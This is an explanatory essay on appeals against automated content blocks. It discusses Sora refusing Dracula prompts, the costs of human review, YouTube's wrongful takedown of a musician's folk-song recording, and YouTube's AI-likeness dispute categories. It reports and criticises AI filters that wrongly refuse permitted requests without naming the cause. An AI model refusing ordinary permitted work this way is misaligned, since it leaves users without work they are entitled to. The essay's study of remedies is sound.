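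An explanation is most useful if it names the work and the matching details. Sora's message about "similarity to third-party content" named neither, so a user who wanted Dracula could not tell what to correct. Explanations can also help people get round the filter. With copyright this is often harmless, because a user who removes the breastplate of keys has done what the studio wanted. With weapons, naming the detail that triggered the block might reveal the step the user was missing, so the explanation has to be vaguer.

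Human review takes more resources than an automatic decision. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), which draws its case study from environmental AI, compares the expected loss from an automatic decision with that from a review, including the reviewer's own mistakes. Suppose a wrong block has a loss of 1, a missed violation 20 and the work of a review 0.5. If reviewers never make mistakes, review has the lowest expected loss for requests with a 2.5% to 50% probability of being a violation. If reviewers misjudge 10% of violations and 10% of acceptable requests, the range shrinks to about 3.3% to 14%. The filter should allow requests below the range and block those above it.

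Even a narrow range can contain many requests. If 2% of a million daily requests fell inside it and each took a minute to review, the operator would need about 42 people working eight-hour days. Users would also have to wait, and few will wait a day for an image. Human review is more practical after a block, for the smaller number of users who object.

### A folk song on YouTube

The writer and musician Samantha Shokin recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic and later posted it on YouTube, where it got about 125,000 views. In October 2026 she found that YouTube had taken it down. Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, traces the removal to a copyright complaint from Media Nov Records, a company that advertises automated takedowns and AI music recognition. Gault reports that YouTube handles such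 complaints with automated systems and tends to approve them.

Shokin filed two counter-notifications, and YouTube rejected both. In its second reply, YouTube said it was "unclear to us whether you have a valid reason" and told her to contact the copyright holder. She tried, but Media Nov didn't answer her emails and she couldn't find a working phone line.

Shokin's appeals had failed, but a reporter's questions got her recording restored. According to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026), Media Nov replied to 404 Media, where Gault works, then asked Shokin for proof of ownership and withdrew its request minutes later. It gave the odd reason that the video had not received any views. The recording was back online about a day later.

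An arrangement of a traditional song can have its own copyright even if the melody is free, and Media Nov pointed to the composer Philip Koutev, who popularised an arrangement of the song in 1963. But owning a recording doesn't settle who owns the arrangement. A competent reviewer would have asked Media Nov which work Shokin had copied, then compared her version with whatever Koutev had added to the traditional song. Media Nov's failure to tell 404 Media which work in its catalogue had triggered the complaint should have been enough on its own to put the video back.

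The outcome of an appeal often depends on what happens if the other side does nothing. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) explains that once YouTube accepts a counter-notification, the claimant has ten business days to show that it has gone to court, or YouTube restores the video. YouTube never accepted Shokin's counter-notification, so the deadline never began and Media Nov could keep her video down without responding.

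She might also have had trouble suing over the complaint. In September 2026, a federal court in Massachusetts held that a copyright owner may send a takedown notice based on a sincere belief in infringement, even an unreasonable one. Gedlu (2026) describes the ruling in *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represents the losing side and plans to appeal.

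Shokin's experience isn't unique. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) reports that somebody claimed the YouTube videos of Murphy Campbell, a singer from North Carolina, although the songs had been in the public domain for over a century. Neither these two cases nor appeal figures can show how common such mistakes are. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of the claims from YouTube's automatic matching system that year, and that more than 65% of those disputes ended in the uploader's favour. Many people don't know they can object or don't think it worth the trouble, so an undisputed claim isn't necessarily correct. The 65% can't be taken as the error rate for all claims either, because people with good grounds are more likely to object, and many claimants let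 the deadline pass.

### YouTube's grounds for dispute

In August 2026 YouTube announced a more structured process for a different kind of complaint, about AI-generated versions of a person's own face or voice. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, points out that each dispute category needs different evidence. For example, consent needs a document, while parody needs an editorial judgement. YouTube will also give the uploader more information than Sora gave people about Dracula, by showing who filed the claim and whose likeness YouTube detected.

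The operator of an AI generator could adapt three of the four categories, but would have to add one for stock elements.

| YouTube's category | Nearest ground for contesting an AI refusal | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Consent | The user has a licence | The licence |
| Parody, Satire, or Public Interest | The result would be a parody, criticism or quotation | The output and its intended use |
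| Claimed Content Doesn't Appear | The filter has matched the wrong work, or a version that is free | The work and version it matched |
| Content Not Altered or Made with AI | None, because the generator makes everything with AI | – |
| None | The shared elements are standard in the genre | A record of which elements are free |

Categories help only if somebody reviews the answers. YouTube hasn't announced how long a review will take, whether a person will conduct it or how many disputes succeed. Social Media Today adds that a likeness claim doesn't count as a strike against the uploader's channel, so people can dispute one without already having a penalty. AI companies could similarly wait to count a refused request against an account until a reviewer has confirmed the violation, except where the possible harm is severe.

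### Appealing against an AI refusal

Once somebody agreed with Shokin, YouTube could simply restore her recording because it still had a copy. When an AI system refuses a prompt, there is often nothing to restore. A successful appeal can only let the user try again, and the new video will differ from the one they would have got the first time. If the filter instead stopped a finished video, the operator could keep it for a few days and release it after an appeal. However, keeping the video reduces privacy and makes little sense for content that is illegal to possess.

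AI refusals also have no separate claimant. On YouTube, Media Nov could withdraw its complaint, and a dispute can be settled by a deadline when the claimant stays silent. An AI company that refuses a prompt on its own initiative both makes the complaint and rules on it, so it needs to set itself a deadline. For a copyright block, it could allow the request if no reviewer has named a protected work and the copied elements within, say, two days. The same default would be reckless for a weapon procedure, where wrongly allowing a request could do far more harm.

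Most refused users will never appeal. A YouTuber whose video is removed loses views and perhaps income, but someone whose prompt for a vampire is refused will usually reword it or use another generator. Users whose prompts the system silently rewrote may not know there is anything to appeal. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses Dracula to 10,000 people and 30 object. Approving those 30 requests leaves 9,970 people without a remedy, and the filter will refuse the next person who asks. The operator should use the first successful appeal to correct the filter's entry for Dracula, then rerun other recent refusals that relied on it. Since there is no removed video to restore, the operator could tell those users that they can now make theirs.
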